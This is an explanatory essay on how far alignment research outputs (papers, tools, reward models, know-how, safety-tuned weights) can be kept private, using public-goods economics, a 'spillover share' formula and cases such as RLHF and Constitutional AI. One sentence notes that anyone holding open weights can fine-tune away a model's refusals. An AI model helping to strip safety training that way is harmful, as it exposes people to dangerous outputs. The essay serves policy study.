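# How far the outputs of alignment research can be kept private

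## Rivalry, excludability and the kinds of goods

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. The companies that build the largest AI models fund much of it, alongside universities, charities and governments. The research produces things that others could use, such as a paper describing a training method or a program that screens a chatbot's answers. A rival company can get some of these for free but cannot get others at any price.

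Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others (rivalry) and whether the holder can keep others out (excludability). This matters for alignment research because a company that cannot keep its safety work to itself is partly paying for its competitors' safety. The competitors may then free-ride, spending less of their own money on safety because the company's spending already provides it.

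### What alignment research produces

A current AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts little by little to improve the model's answers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, explains that weights capture what a model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can therefore run the model. They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Developers fine-tune a model to decline dangerous requests, but someone else with the weights can fine-tune it to comply again.

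Developers also train helper models. A reward model scores another model's answers. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that score well. A safety classifier flags or blocks harmful requests or answers once the public is using the main model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the strongest closed ones. Even when a company keeps its weights private, a competitor can obtain some of what they contain through distillation, which means asking the company's model a very large number of questions and training another model on the replies.

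Alignment research has five main kinds of output, roughly in order from the hardest to keep private to the easiest:

- published ideas and papers
- open tools, datasets and test sets (a test set is a fixed collection of questions or tasks for measuring how a model behaves)
- trained reward models and safety classifiers
- know-how held by research teams, part of it tacit, meaning skill that people have not written down or cannot write down in full
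- safety-tuned model weights, meaning the weights of a model that its developer has already trained to behave safely

### Two properties, four kinds of goods

A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it, or a less valuable version, for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with a Bruckner symphony, which one listener can enjoy without leaving less for others. Excludability is the degree to which a good's holder can stop others from using it at an acceptable cost. A landowner can keep people out of a field by fencing it, but someone who pays for a streetlight cannot stop the neighbours from using its light.

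Each property can occur without the other, which gives four combinations.

| | Holder can keep others out | Holder cannot keep others out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rival** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool good: fish in the open sea |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: a film in a half-empty cinema | Public good: street lighting |

Economists took about two decades to fill in this table. In 1954, Paul Samuelson defined collective consumption goods as those where one person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption", which covers only non-rivalry. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces the two-part definition to Richard Musgrave, a specialist in public finance, although later accounts often credit Samuelson with both properties. Musgrave stressed exclusion from the start,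 first used both criteria together in a paper published in 1969, and published the two-by-two table in a 1973 textbook with Peggy Musgrave.

Samuelson's scheme covered only purely private and purely public goods. Buchanan (1965) addressed the goods in between in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*. His example was a swimming pool that no single household would buy but that a group can share while excluding non-members. Extra members lower everyone's dues but eventually overcrowd the pool, so a club has an optimal size. Buchanan doubted that many goods, if any, were purely public in Samuelson's sense.

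Vincent and Elinor Ostrom filled the remaining cell in 1977. They had studied groundwater basins in California, where each user's pumping left less for the rest and no one could easily keep new users out. Cole and McGinnis, in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*, give the fishery as the clearest case, because a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others, and nobody owns a fish until someone catches it.

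Samuelson and Musgrave disagreed for years about whether rivalry or excludability mattered more. Musgrave worried that if nobody can be kept out, people will enjoy a good without contributing, and a private supplier cannot recover its costs. Samuelson answered that exclusion is often a mistake even where it is easy. In a 1959 draft that Desmarais-Tremblay found among his papers, he wrote that a toll collector could charge every driver on an uncrowded road, then asked, "But should we?" Another car on an empty road takes nothing from other drivers, so when a toll deters someone, that person loses the trip and nobody else gains road space they needed. Musgrave had come to share this view by about 1970. A safety technique resembles the empty road. When a company withholds one from a competitor, the competitor's users lose protection, and the company has no more of the technique than if it had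 shared it, although someone must still pay to develop it.

### Ideas are non-rival, and skill is not

Romer (1990) argued in *Endogenous Technological Change* that the technology behind economic growth is non-rival and partly excludable, which makes it neither an ordinary good nor a public good. Instructions for making something are non-rival because, once someone has worked them out, people can use them again and again at no further cost. He inferred that they are partly excludable because firms spend their own money on finding better ones, which they would not do unless they could keep at least part of the benefit.

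Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it does not need to design the drive again. Alignment methods can be reused in the same way. A team that finds a better way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests can apply it to the next model, and so can anyone else who learns of it.

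Human skill, unlike a design, is rival. Romer's example is the ability to add. A person who can add can be in only one place at a time and can solve only so many problems in a day. Teaching a second person to add also costs as much as teaching the first, whereas copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it. A researcher's skill is therefore rival, while the method the researcher writes down is non-rival, even though both may come from the same month's work.

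A company's method is non-rival in the economist's sense because it still works as well for the company when a competitor uses it too. The company may lose customers to the competitor, which gives it a motive to exclude others from the method but does not make the method rival.

### Excludability is a matter of degree

*The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) points out that economists usually treat the two properties as fixed features of a good. This is roughly right for rivalry, at least on Romer's account, which makes rivalry a purely technological attribute. Excludability depends on the law as well as on technology, and both change. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to a radio broadcast, but digital transmission lets broadcasters lock out people who have not paid. Cars would stop being excludable if locks became expensive or the police stopped pursuing car thieves,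 an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the economist Harold Demsetz. Cost can also make exclusion impractical. Romer notes that a shopping centre could police every space in its car park, but doing so would cost more than the spaces are worth.

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) placed goods on a scale from low to high excludability rather than classing them as excludable or not. Three measurements can place an output of alignment research on such a scale. The first is how much of the output's value a rival can copy. The second is how soon the rival has a working copy, since a safety technique for this year's models may be of little use in two years. The third is how much the rival must spend to use the copy, since even a freely available method may need skilled staff and a lot of computing.

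These combine into a single number, the spillover share: the fraction, from 0 to 1, of an output's safety value that a rival obtains without paying for it. Take the output's full value to be what it would be worth to the rival if the rival had all of it, at once and for free. A simple version of the share is then

*s* = *v* × *t* − *c*

where *v* is the fraction of the value that the rival can copy, *t* is the fraction of the output's useful life still to run when the copy starts working, and *c* is the rival's spending on the copy as a fraction of the full value. If the result is negative, the rival does better not to copy, and *s* is 0.

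Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety classifier would be worth $10 million to a rival over a useful life of two years. The rival builds an imitation that delivers 80% of the benefit, takes six months to get running and costs $2 million. Then *v* is 0.8, *t* is 0.75 and *c* is 0.2, so *s* is 0.4, or $4 million worth of safety that the rival did not pay for.

Nobody can measure safety value this precisely, and the formula assumes that the value arrives evenly over time, which is wrong if most of the danger comes in the first weeks after a model's launch. The formula still helps distinguish cases that look alike. An output can have a spillover share of 0.4 because rivals get a poor copy immediately or because they get a perfect copy late, and a company that wanted to lower the share would do different things in each case. A published method can also have a share well below 1 if applying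 it takes a large computing budget, since publication makes only the idea free.

Rivals also differ in how much of the benefit they can get without paying. Mancur Olson's example of a partly public good, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, is a parade that people in tall buildings along the route watch for free while others buy tickets for the stands. Similarly, a large AI company with its own alignment team can use a paper that a small company may be unable to use at all.

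Musgrave used a forerunner of this number in his 1969 paper. In his example, two neighbours each pay to treat the water of the same river, and each one's benefit depends on their own spending plus the other's spending multiplied by a weight, γ. At a weight of 0 the neighbour's spending does nothing for them, and at 1 it is as good as their own. In 1979, Zvi Griliches split the benefits of a firm's research into an excludable part that the firm pursues on purpose and a non-excludable part that arises as a side effect. Romer accepted that research benefits can be partly excludable but objected that this model treated the excludable part as an ordinary rival input. Keeping a method secret changes who may reuse it but does not make it less reusable.

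### How a holder keeps others out

Secrecy is the simplest way to keep a discovery private. It requires no legal work, only that few people know. It weakens as more people find out, and it does not protect against a competitor who makes the same discovery independently.

To get a patent, an inventor must disclose the invention, and in return the law forbids others to use it without permission for a fixed term. Copyright covers only the text of a paper or the code of a program, not the underlying idea, so a competitor may read a copyrighted paper and write its own program that uses the same idea.

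Companies use contracts to require confidentiality from employees, set conditions on software licenses, and forbid customers from training competing models on a model's answers. These contracts bind only the people who sign them, so they don't restrict a stranger who finds a leaked copy.

Technical control of access suits trained models best. Romer's 1990 examples were encryption and copy protection for computer programs. For AI, the usual method is for a company to keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send questions over the internet, so they get answers without ever holding the model. This method is vulnerable to distillation because the answers carry some of what the model has learned, which is one reason companies back up the technical barrier with a contract.

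No means of exclusion is absolute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that no fence is impossible to climb. A fence mostly shows what the owner wants and makes those wishes harder to ignore, and the owner relies on the courts to enforce them. People also put more effort into fences when they expect to need them. The same entry reports a suggestion that some goods are public because governments provide them for free, which leaves private firms no reason to invent ways of charging. Something similar may be true of alignment research, where researchers usually publish their findings and few have had reason to learn how well they could keep one private.

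### Withholding and release

Cole and McGinnis complain that writers constantly confuse a resource with the arrangements people make for managing it. A fishery is hard to fence whether or not a village has rules about who may fish there. Similarly, whether a company *can* withhold a research output depends on the output, the law and the available technology, not on whether the company chooses to withhold it. Companies give away many things that they could easily have kept.

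A new finding is excludable while it stays in a company's internal notes, because only a handful of people know it and the company decides who else will. Once the company publishes it, the finding is available to every reader, and the share of its benefits that spills over to others usually jumps. Publication makes the finding a public good without changing its content.

Release, meaning making an output available outside the company that produced it, cannot be undone. Readers of a paper keep what they learned from it, although a patent can restrict what they do with the idea. The Singapore Consensus describes open-weight models as spreading across borders and being difficult for any single developer to control. A developer can take down the original file but cannot delete the copies on other people's machines or prevent their owners from fine-tuning them.

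This asymmetry gives a company some reason to hesitate, since it can still release later but cannot take a release back. The reason is weaker for safety methods than for powerful models, because while a company waits, its competitors may be selling models without the protection, and the method's useful life is running out. As with Samuelson's empty road, every month of delay turns away users who would have cost nothing to serve.

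Release can also be partial. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness for open-weight models, based on demonstrated safety and the risk in context. A company could share an output with a few outside researchers under contract, then with more, and only later with everyone. Each step before full release still excludes some people, but every new holder could leak the output, and the company can't undo a step. After a full release, the company still controls the next version. For an output that goes out of date quickly, such as a classifier that must keep up with new attacks on a model, the next version may be most of what a competitor wants.

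## Safety from AI catastrophe and the research behind it

There would be no need to sort the outputs of alignment research if all of them were public goods. A common argument implies that they are:

1. Freedom from AI catastrophe benefits everyone, and nobody can shut anyone else out of it.
2. Safety research helps to bring that freedom about.
3. So safety research is a public good.

Writers seldom set out all three steps. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) simply asserts the third to explain why AI developers have trouble coordinating to pay for such research. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) goes directly from calling safety a public good to claiming that developers have an incentive to free-ride on safety-enhancing data. The first two steps are mostly right, but the third does not follow from them, because a good can differ from its inputs in both rivalry and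 excludability.

### Who benefits from safety

Protection from the largest AI disasters is the hardest to restrict to people who pay for it. Preventing an AI system from escaping human control and killing most people would protect someone who had paid nothing as fully as someone who had paid a great deal. Protection from smaller harms can sometimes be restricted. A chatbot that gives reliable medical advice protects the people who use it, and the company can limit it to subscribers. Other harms fall on people who don't use the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI-generated intimate images of people who never consented to them. A company that blocks such images protects people who may never have dealt with it, and it has no practical way to charge them.

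Some benefits of a good outcome can also be excludable. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Wulfsohn, 2016), an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, classes safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) that serves all of humanity as a global public good, meaning one whose benefits reach people across the world. Yet one of Wulfsohn's main worries is that a government controlling such a system would keep the benefits for its own country or political allies. Such a government could exclude others from the wealth superintelligence creates, although nobody can exclude them from having survived its arrival. The first step therefore holds for freedom from catastrophe, but not for everything people hope to get from safe AI.

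### A public good made with private inputs

Clean air is a standard public good, and companies can make it with patented filters. In 1955, American carmakers agreed to license their smog-control patents to one another. General Motors developed a device that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine, and according to TIME's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy*, carmakers fitted it to all cars from the 1963 models on without paying royalties. The Justice Department sued the companies in 1969, alleging among other things that they had agreed to delay the device by a year. The companies denied wrongdoing.

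The companies settled without a trial. The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California orders each manufacturer to license the patents covered by the 1955 agreement for free to anyone who asks in writing. The order served a purpose because the devices were not already public goods. People who had never owned a car breathed whatever cleaner air the devices produced, but the patents remained a club good that the carmakers shared. If the allegation of delay was true, the case also shows that free access to a safety device does not guarantee its prompt use.

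In public health, too, private goods help produce a public good. *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods* describes herd immunity, where enough people are immune to stop a disease spreading, as a standard example of a public good. But a dose of vaccine is a private good, since only one person can have it and a clinic can refuse to give it. Smith and MacKellar (2007), in *Global public goods and the global health agenda*, count the control of infectious disease as a global public good but class most of the goods and services that produce health as private. They call a working health system an "access good" because countries need it to provide a global public good, though it is not one itself. Computing power and trained staff play a similar part in AI safety.

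Some inputs to public goods are public goods themselves. *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods* (Ress, 2013) reports that the World Health Organization distinguishes final public goods, such as the eradication of polio, from intermediate public goods that contribute to them. A published safety method could well be an intermediate public good. To show that it is, someone has to check whether the method's holder could keep others from using it.

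*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably spend too little on exploratory safety research because the costs come first and much of the benefit goes to others. It leaves open how much of the necessary work is exploratory and how much consists of small improvements to existing methods, so the argument may hold for only some safety research.

### Two reasons to spend too little

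A company may underspend on safety because the harm from its products falls on other people, which is the market failure that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. It may also underspend because rivals can copy its research. The three-step argument combines these reasons, but they call for different remedies. Keeping every research result secret forever would not remove the first reason, and making the company pay for all the harm it caused would not remove the second.

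Trout's proposal handles safety from AI catastrophe and the research behind it separately. Developers of large models would have to join a government insurance program and pay fees that rise with the risk of each training run, so that they bear more of the cost of possible disasters. A separate program would help them pay for the research they need to lower their fees. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add a top-up that grows with the square of the number of contributors.

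This funding rule does not require all safety research to be a public good. A project whose results one developer could keep to itself would probably attract only that developer's money, and under the standard formula a project with a single contributor gets no top-up. A project useful to ten developers could attract money from all ten and receive a large top-up. The scheme would therefore partly separate research that is a public good from research that is not, a distinction missing from Trout's premise.

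### Three layers of AI safety

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) covers the question in the most detail. The report, by sixteen researchers at institutions including Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and Tsinghua University, divides the public goods relevant to advanced AI into three layers. In each layer, it describes things that people can share without loss and limits on who can make or use them.

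| Layer | What people can share | What limits its use or supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Evaluation tools, testing frameworks and safety protocols | Constant upkeep, and overlap with work that makes models more capable |
| Knowledge | Scientific understanding of AI and of how to govern it | Expertise concentrated in certain institutions and regions |
| Institutional | Best practices and plans for responding to incidents | The specialised staff and organisations needed to carry them out |

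On the technical layer, they compare the basic safety and reliability of AI systems to clean air. They write that competition between states may make particular safety measures less freely available, but would not necessarily make safety itself less of a public good. They are less definite about knowledge, which they say may be a public good or a tool for producing one.

Blomquist and colleagues say that the tools and resources for achieving AI safety "may themselves be excludable or rivalrous", and they put computing power, research funding and specialised talent in both categories. By their account, therefore, most of what a safety team spends its budget on is private.

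They make a stronger claim about the knowledge this work produces. Intellectual property law may temporarily restrict knowledge from advances in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and robustness (a model's ability to behave well under unusual or hostile conditions), but they argue that this knowledge eventually influences practice across the field. Their evidence is that AI safety researchers have historically posted their papers and code openly.

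That is evidence of what researchers chose to release, not of what a company could withhold. The norm could also change as safety methods become commercially valuable. The delay implied by "eventually" matters a good deal too. If a method is useful for two years and stays secret for the first eighteen months, a rival gets at most a quarter of its value (the *t* in the spillover share), even if the secret comes out in full. Unlike a patent, a trade secret lasts as long as the holder can keep it.

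Blomquist and colleagues leave open whether robustness measures and testing frameworks might sometimes have excludable benefits even though their failures harm everyone. The definitions allow this. A company could exclude rivals from a robustness technique by keeping it as a trade secret, and a rival without the technique could then release a model that causes harm worldwide.

They also see a danger in calling safety a global public good. If governments treat it as one, companies may expect to have to share their advances while paying for the development themselves, and so may invest less. This problem would arise even for research that companies could easily have kept private.

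### What the Venice statement and AI Impacts classify

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The participants included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good".

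Blomquist and colleagues read the statement as saying that safety protocols and verification methods are themselves public goods. The statement's wording bases the label on how far the risks reach, which supports the first step of the argument but leaves open whether the research is a public good. The statement also calls on states, philanthropists and companies to pay for independent safety research through a set of global funds. The version Gardels printed in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets the eventual target at a third of spending on AI research and development, while the unofficial copy in the AGORA database of AI policy documents has the vaguer "significant fraction".

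To "recognize" something as a global public good could mean describing it as one or demanding that it be treated as one. *Vaccine nationalism will persist* reports that during the Covid-19 pandemic, international organisations called for vaccination to be declared a global public good, meaning that governments should make it available to everyone. Such a declaration could not make doses non-rival. Smith and MacKellar quote a definition of a global public good as one from which it would be "irrational to exclude" any nation. This definition concerns whether nations ought to exclude others, whereas a good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it.

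If the third step of the argument means that companies ought to share safety methods, it may well be true. Withholding a method may be as wasteful as charging a toll on an empty road, to use Samuelson's example. But it doesn't follow that rivals will free-ride, because a company that ought to share a method may still keep it private, and then its rivals can't use it.

Wulfsohn breaks the outcome into parts using a scheme from the economist Scott Barrett, which sorts global public goods by whose effort determines the supply. The technical problems of safe superintelligence, on their own, fall under "single best effort", as does asteroid defense. One capable country can do the work for everyone, and often has good reason to. Stopping governments from seizing the benefits falls under "mutual restraint", since it requires all of them to hold back.

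The asteroid comparison works if only one project ever builds superintelligence. That project could keep its safety method secret and still protect everyone, just as a country that deflects an asteroid doesn't have to explain how. A single project is closer to Wulfsohn's scenario, in which governments lead development, than to the present, when several companies build advanced models. With many developers, a safety method protects people only from the models that use it. Safety then depends on what Barrett calls the "weakest link", a term Blomquist and colleagues apply to AI. Unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone, so even a very good method helps little if the most careless developer never gets it.

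### When one company's failure harms everyone

The best reply in defense of the public-good view is that every company's safety may depend on the least safe one. If a catastrophe at any company would ruin all of them, a company that withholds a safety method from its rivals loses much of the method's value.

Suppose three companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing such a catastrophe, and one of them finds a method that halves the chance for any company that uses it. Without the method, the overall risk is about 27%. If only the inventor uses it, the risk falls to about 23%. If all three use it, the risk falls to about 14%. An inventor that keeps the method to itself gives up more than two-thirds of the possible reduction in risk.

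This is a self-interested reason to release safety methods, but it does not make them public goods. The inventor in the example can withhold the method, so it is excludable.

The reply also considers only protection from shared disasters, but a safety method can be valuable in other ways. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post that its author calls speculative in places, lists commercial reasons to withhold a safety method. A company may want a reputation as the only safe supplier, or a head start on rivals when regulation tightens. The post suggests that lack of time and other innocent causes probably explain most unpublished safety work at AI companies. But it also cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, in which interviewees at self-driving car companies regarded safety knowledge as private and a source of competitive advantage. Shared risk may not outweigh such motives.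 In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe at any company destroys every company's stake, yet the companies still race for the commercial lead.

Rivals must also be willing to use what they receive. Another forum post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe), argues that financial incentives may lead reckless companies to reject even convincing safety research. If neither rival in the example would adopt the method, releasing it would leave the risk at 23%.

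The reply is therefore strongest for methods that protect against shared disasters, cost little to adopt and give their owner hardly any commercial advantage. Such methods seem to exist. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says certain safety advances offer "minimal competitive edge" and compares them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share.

Even then, the inventor has reason to share only with companies that could cause the disaster. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear power companies began to see themselves as "hostages of each other", because a disaster at one plant could damage the whole industry. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*, their chief executives attend a closed session each year at which the industry's safety body ranks them from best to worst.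 Everyone living near a reactor benefits if the weakest plants improve, but the ranking is a club good, available only to the companies in the session.

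## Published ideas and papers

The nuclear executives can keep their ranking private because they hear it in a closed room, but a company that publishes a paper can no longer keep its ideas private. Published ideas are therefore closer to pure public goods than anything else alignment research produces. How much the company gives up by publishing depends on how long it could have kept the idea secret.

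### How one safety method spread

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a reward model that has learned which answers people prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that RLHF began as a safety technique but also made AI systems more helpful. By 2022 OpenAI was using it to teach language models to follow instructions.

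In December 2022 Anthropic, a competitor of both companies, published a method that built on RLHF and replaced part of it. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues aimed to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. The method starts from a short list of written principles, the constitution. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better. The developer trains a reward model on these choices instead of human judgements about harm.

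Two years later, the Chinese competitor DeepSeek was using the method. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model cites Anthropic's paper and describes applying constitutional AI to questions where no program can check the answer. The model voted on the quality of answers, and DeepSeek used the votes to guide the model's training.

An idea passed from OpenAI and DeepMind to Anthropic, and then to DeepSeek, through papers that anyone could read for free. DeepSeek's use of Anthropic's method didn't make it work any worse for Anthropic, but Anthropic had no practical way to take it back.

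The method was also cheap to copy. Bai and colleagues wanted partly to avoid collecting new human labels every time a developer changes what it wants from a model. Those labels are a private input that each company has to buy for itself. A rival that adopts the method saves on them just as Anthropic does, which lowers *c*, the cost term in the spillover share. The rival still needs a capable model, computing power and staff who can make a published method work.

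However, a rival can copy a safety method without gaining much safety. Constitutional AI works with whatever principles a developer writes down. DeepSeek reported that its version improved the model's results on subjective evaluations, where a judge rates how good the answers are. A model can improve on those without becoming harder to misuse. The spillover share counts only safety value, so a company that copies the whole method but uses it mainly to make answers more pleasing has a low *v*.

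### How long an unpublished idea stays secret

Most of the evidence on industrial secrets comes from manufacturing. In a 1985 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how fast information reached their rivals. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. The details of how the product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

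Even someone who knows how a product works needs time and money to copy it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises earlier research in which he and his colleagues studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long, but the figures varied widely. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as developing the original, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that its patents didn't reveal.

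Patents did not stop imitation either. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, and by about 30% for prescription drugs.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business which protections worked. The executives rated each one from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), separately for new products and for new processes, meaning ways of making things. These were the average ratings:

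| Means of protection | New processes | New products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead time over competitors | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Getting better with practice sooner than competitors | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Patents to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |

Secrecy protects processes better than products. Levin and colleagues explain that a firm wants customers to see and handle its new product, and a competitor can buy one and take it apart, whereas the firm can keep its production line out of sight.

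An alignment method is much more like a process than a product, because customers see a model's answers but not the training that produced them. A competitor may notice that a model has stopped giving evasive refusals and infer that a method for this exists, without learning what it is. If the manufacturing evidence carries over, a company can expect moderate protection from secrecy, more from being ahead of competitors, and little from patents. The executives thought patents had a serious weakness because competitors could legally invent around them, and computer makers rated patents below the average for both products and processes.

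*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a similar survey from 1994, which received answers from 1,478 American research laboratories and analysed 1,165 of them. Laboratories gave the percentage of their innovations that each means of protection had effectively protected, rather than a rating. Secrecy and lead time were level for products, at just over 50% each, and secrecy was clearly highest for processes.

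Secrecy ranked much higher among firms' protections in 1994 than in 1983, when Levin and colleagues did their fieldwork. Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in 33 industries that both surveys covered. The number of industries where secrecy was among the top two protections rose from 0 to 24 for products and from 12 to 31 for processes. The two surveys asked their questions differently, so the size of the change is uncertain, but a separate survey of 236 firms in 1995 also ranked secrecy well above patents. Cohen and colleagues don't know what caused the rise, but they suspect stronger competition, partly because a firm can tighten secrecy quickly and at little cost, whereas lead time takes years to build. When they put the same questions to Japanese firms, however, secrecy came last among the main protections.

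A rival can also develop a secret technology independently, without any leak. Levin and colleagues asked executives how firms learn about each other's technology. They rated independent research highest, ahead of licensing, and put publications and technical meetings in the middle. Executives in 74 of 129 industries estimated that a competitor could produce its own version of a typical unpatented process within a year. For a major process, those in only 22 industries gave that estimate, and most of the rest said one to three years.

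Publishing an idea helps it reach other organisations sooner, but this can still take years. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long ideas take to move between organisations. Between firms, the most common lag was 3.3 years for published science and 4.8 years for technology. The gaps were similar for Constitutional AI. Anthropic's method came five years after RLHF, and DeepSeek's came two years after that. These gaps are measured between papers, and the companies probably started using the ideas before publishing them.

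An example with invented figures applies these findings to show how much publication changes the spillover share. Suppose a safety method costs $4 million to develop and would be worth $10 million to a rival over two years. If the company keeps it secret, the details leak after a year, as in Mansfield's study. The rival then spends $2.6 million, or 65% of the development cost, and immediately has a full copy. This makes *v* 1, *t* 0.5 and *c* 0.26, so *s* is 0.24. If the company publishes on the first day and the rival needs three months and $1 million to put the method to use, *t* is 0.875, *c* is 0.1 and *s* is about 0.78.

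The figure for the secret method is probably too low for AI, because Mansfield's imitation costs include factories and marketing, which a company copying a training method doesn't need. But the estimate also leaves out the time needed to build the copy, and including it would lower the figure. If the method is useful for only two years, another six months of delay would bring the rival's gain close to zero. Lead time matters so much in a fast-moving field because the secret has to last only until the method is out of date.

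### What AI companies publish

Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways of using human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, ten were about robustness, and nine were about safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities. No other topic had more than three. They found no papers on controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers, or on the risks from many AI systems interacting.

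A count of papers does not show whether a company did no research on a topic or did some and left it unpublished. Delaney and colleagues tried to address this by asking which kinds of research a company would want to do anyway, for its reputation, to satisfy regulators or to make its products more useful. If a topic has few papers and companies have little incentive to study it, the most likely explanation is that little research is being done. They put three topics in this group: safety by design, the interaction of many AI systems, and the deliberate creation of small misbehaving models for study. Unpublished work is more likely on topics with few papers but strong incentives.

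*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a broader survey. It identifies 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, all written between January 2020 and March 2025 at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. Only 383 of the safety papers had an author at one of the companies. The 9,439 total seems to include the safety papers twice, once on their own and once among all generative AI papers. If so, safety's share is about 14% rather than 12%.

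The companies' papers have far more influence than their number suggests. Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and found that company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations each, against 22 for the universities' papers. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Citations are a rough measure of use, but these suggest that a lot of other people's work builds on what the companies publish.

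The companies publish much less about the safety measures around a finished product. Only four of the papers Strauss and colleagues collected were about moderation and filtering, which every large chatbot relies on. They also found signs that researchers published less overall in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. DeepMind had by then taken on Google's Gemini models, so some of the fall may reflect a move from research to product work.

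Some of it was probably deliberate. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. The changes applied to AI research in general, and the accounts do not show how many safety papers they delayed.

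A six-month embargo on a method with a useful life of two years cuts *t* from 1 to 0.75 at most. The rival still gets most of the value, and the embargo mainly protects the months around a product launch. A defence against a new kind of attack may be obsolete within a year, so the same embargo would deny the rival half the value or more.

Staff at the other two companies have given mixed accounts. The forum post that listed commercial motives for withholding safety methods also included recollections from current and former employees. One former OpenAI employee wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. But a former member of OpenAI's technical staff said the Superalignment team, which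 studied how to control future AI systems and has since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish.

A senior Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said more recently that researchers were generally free to publish but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. These are the recollections of a handful of people, several of them anonymous, and the companies they describe change quickly.

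### Why safety results stay unpublished

Writing a paper takes time that a researcher could spend on the next experiment. Delaney and colleagues mention this as one of the mundane reasons for not publishing, and the Anthropic staff describe the same trade-off. Lack of time would mostly affect small results, whatever their subject. It cannot explain an embargo, which holds back papers that are already written.

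A desire to stay ahead of competitors explains an embargo much better. The company eventually publishes the result, but only after its own products have benefited. Self-driving car companies keep crash data to themselves for a similar reason. Yet the publication counts do not fit a general policy of hiding whatever is commercially useful. Work on human feedback probably does more than any other kind of safety research to make a chatbot pleasant to use, and it was the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count. The companies may do so much of this work that even a small published fraction makes a long list. Or they may have published it before they understood its value, since RLHF was five years old when ChatGPT made it famous.

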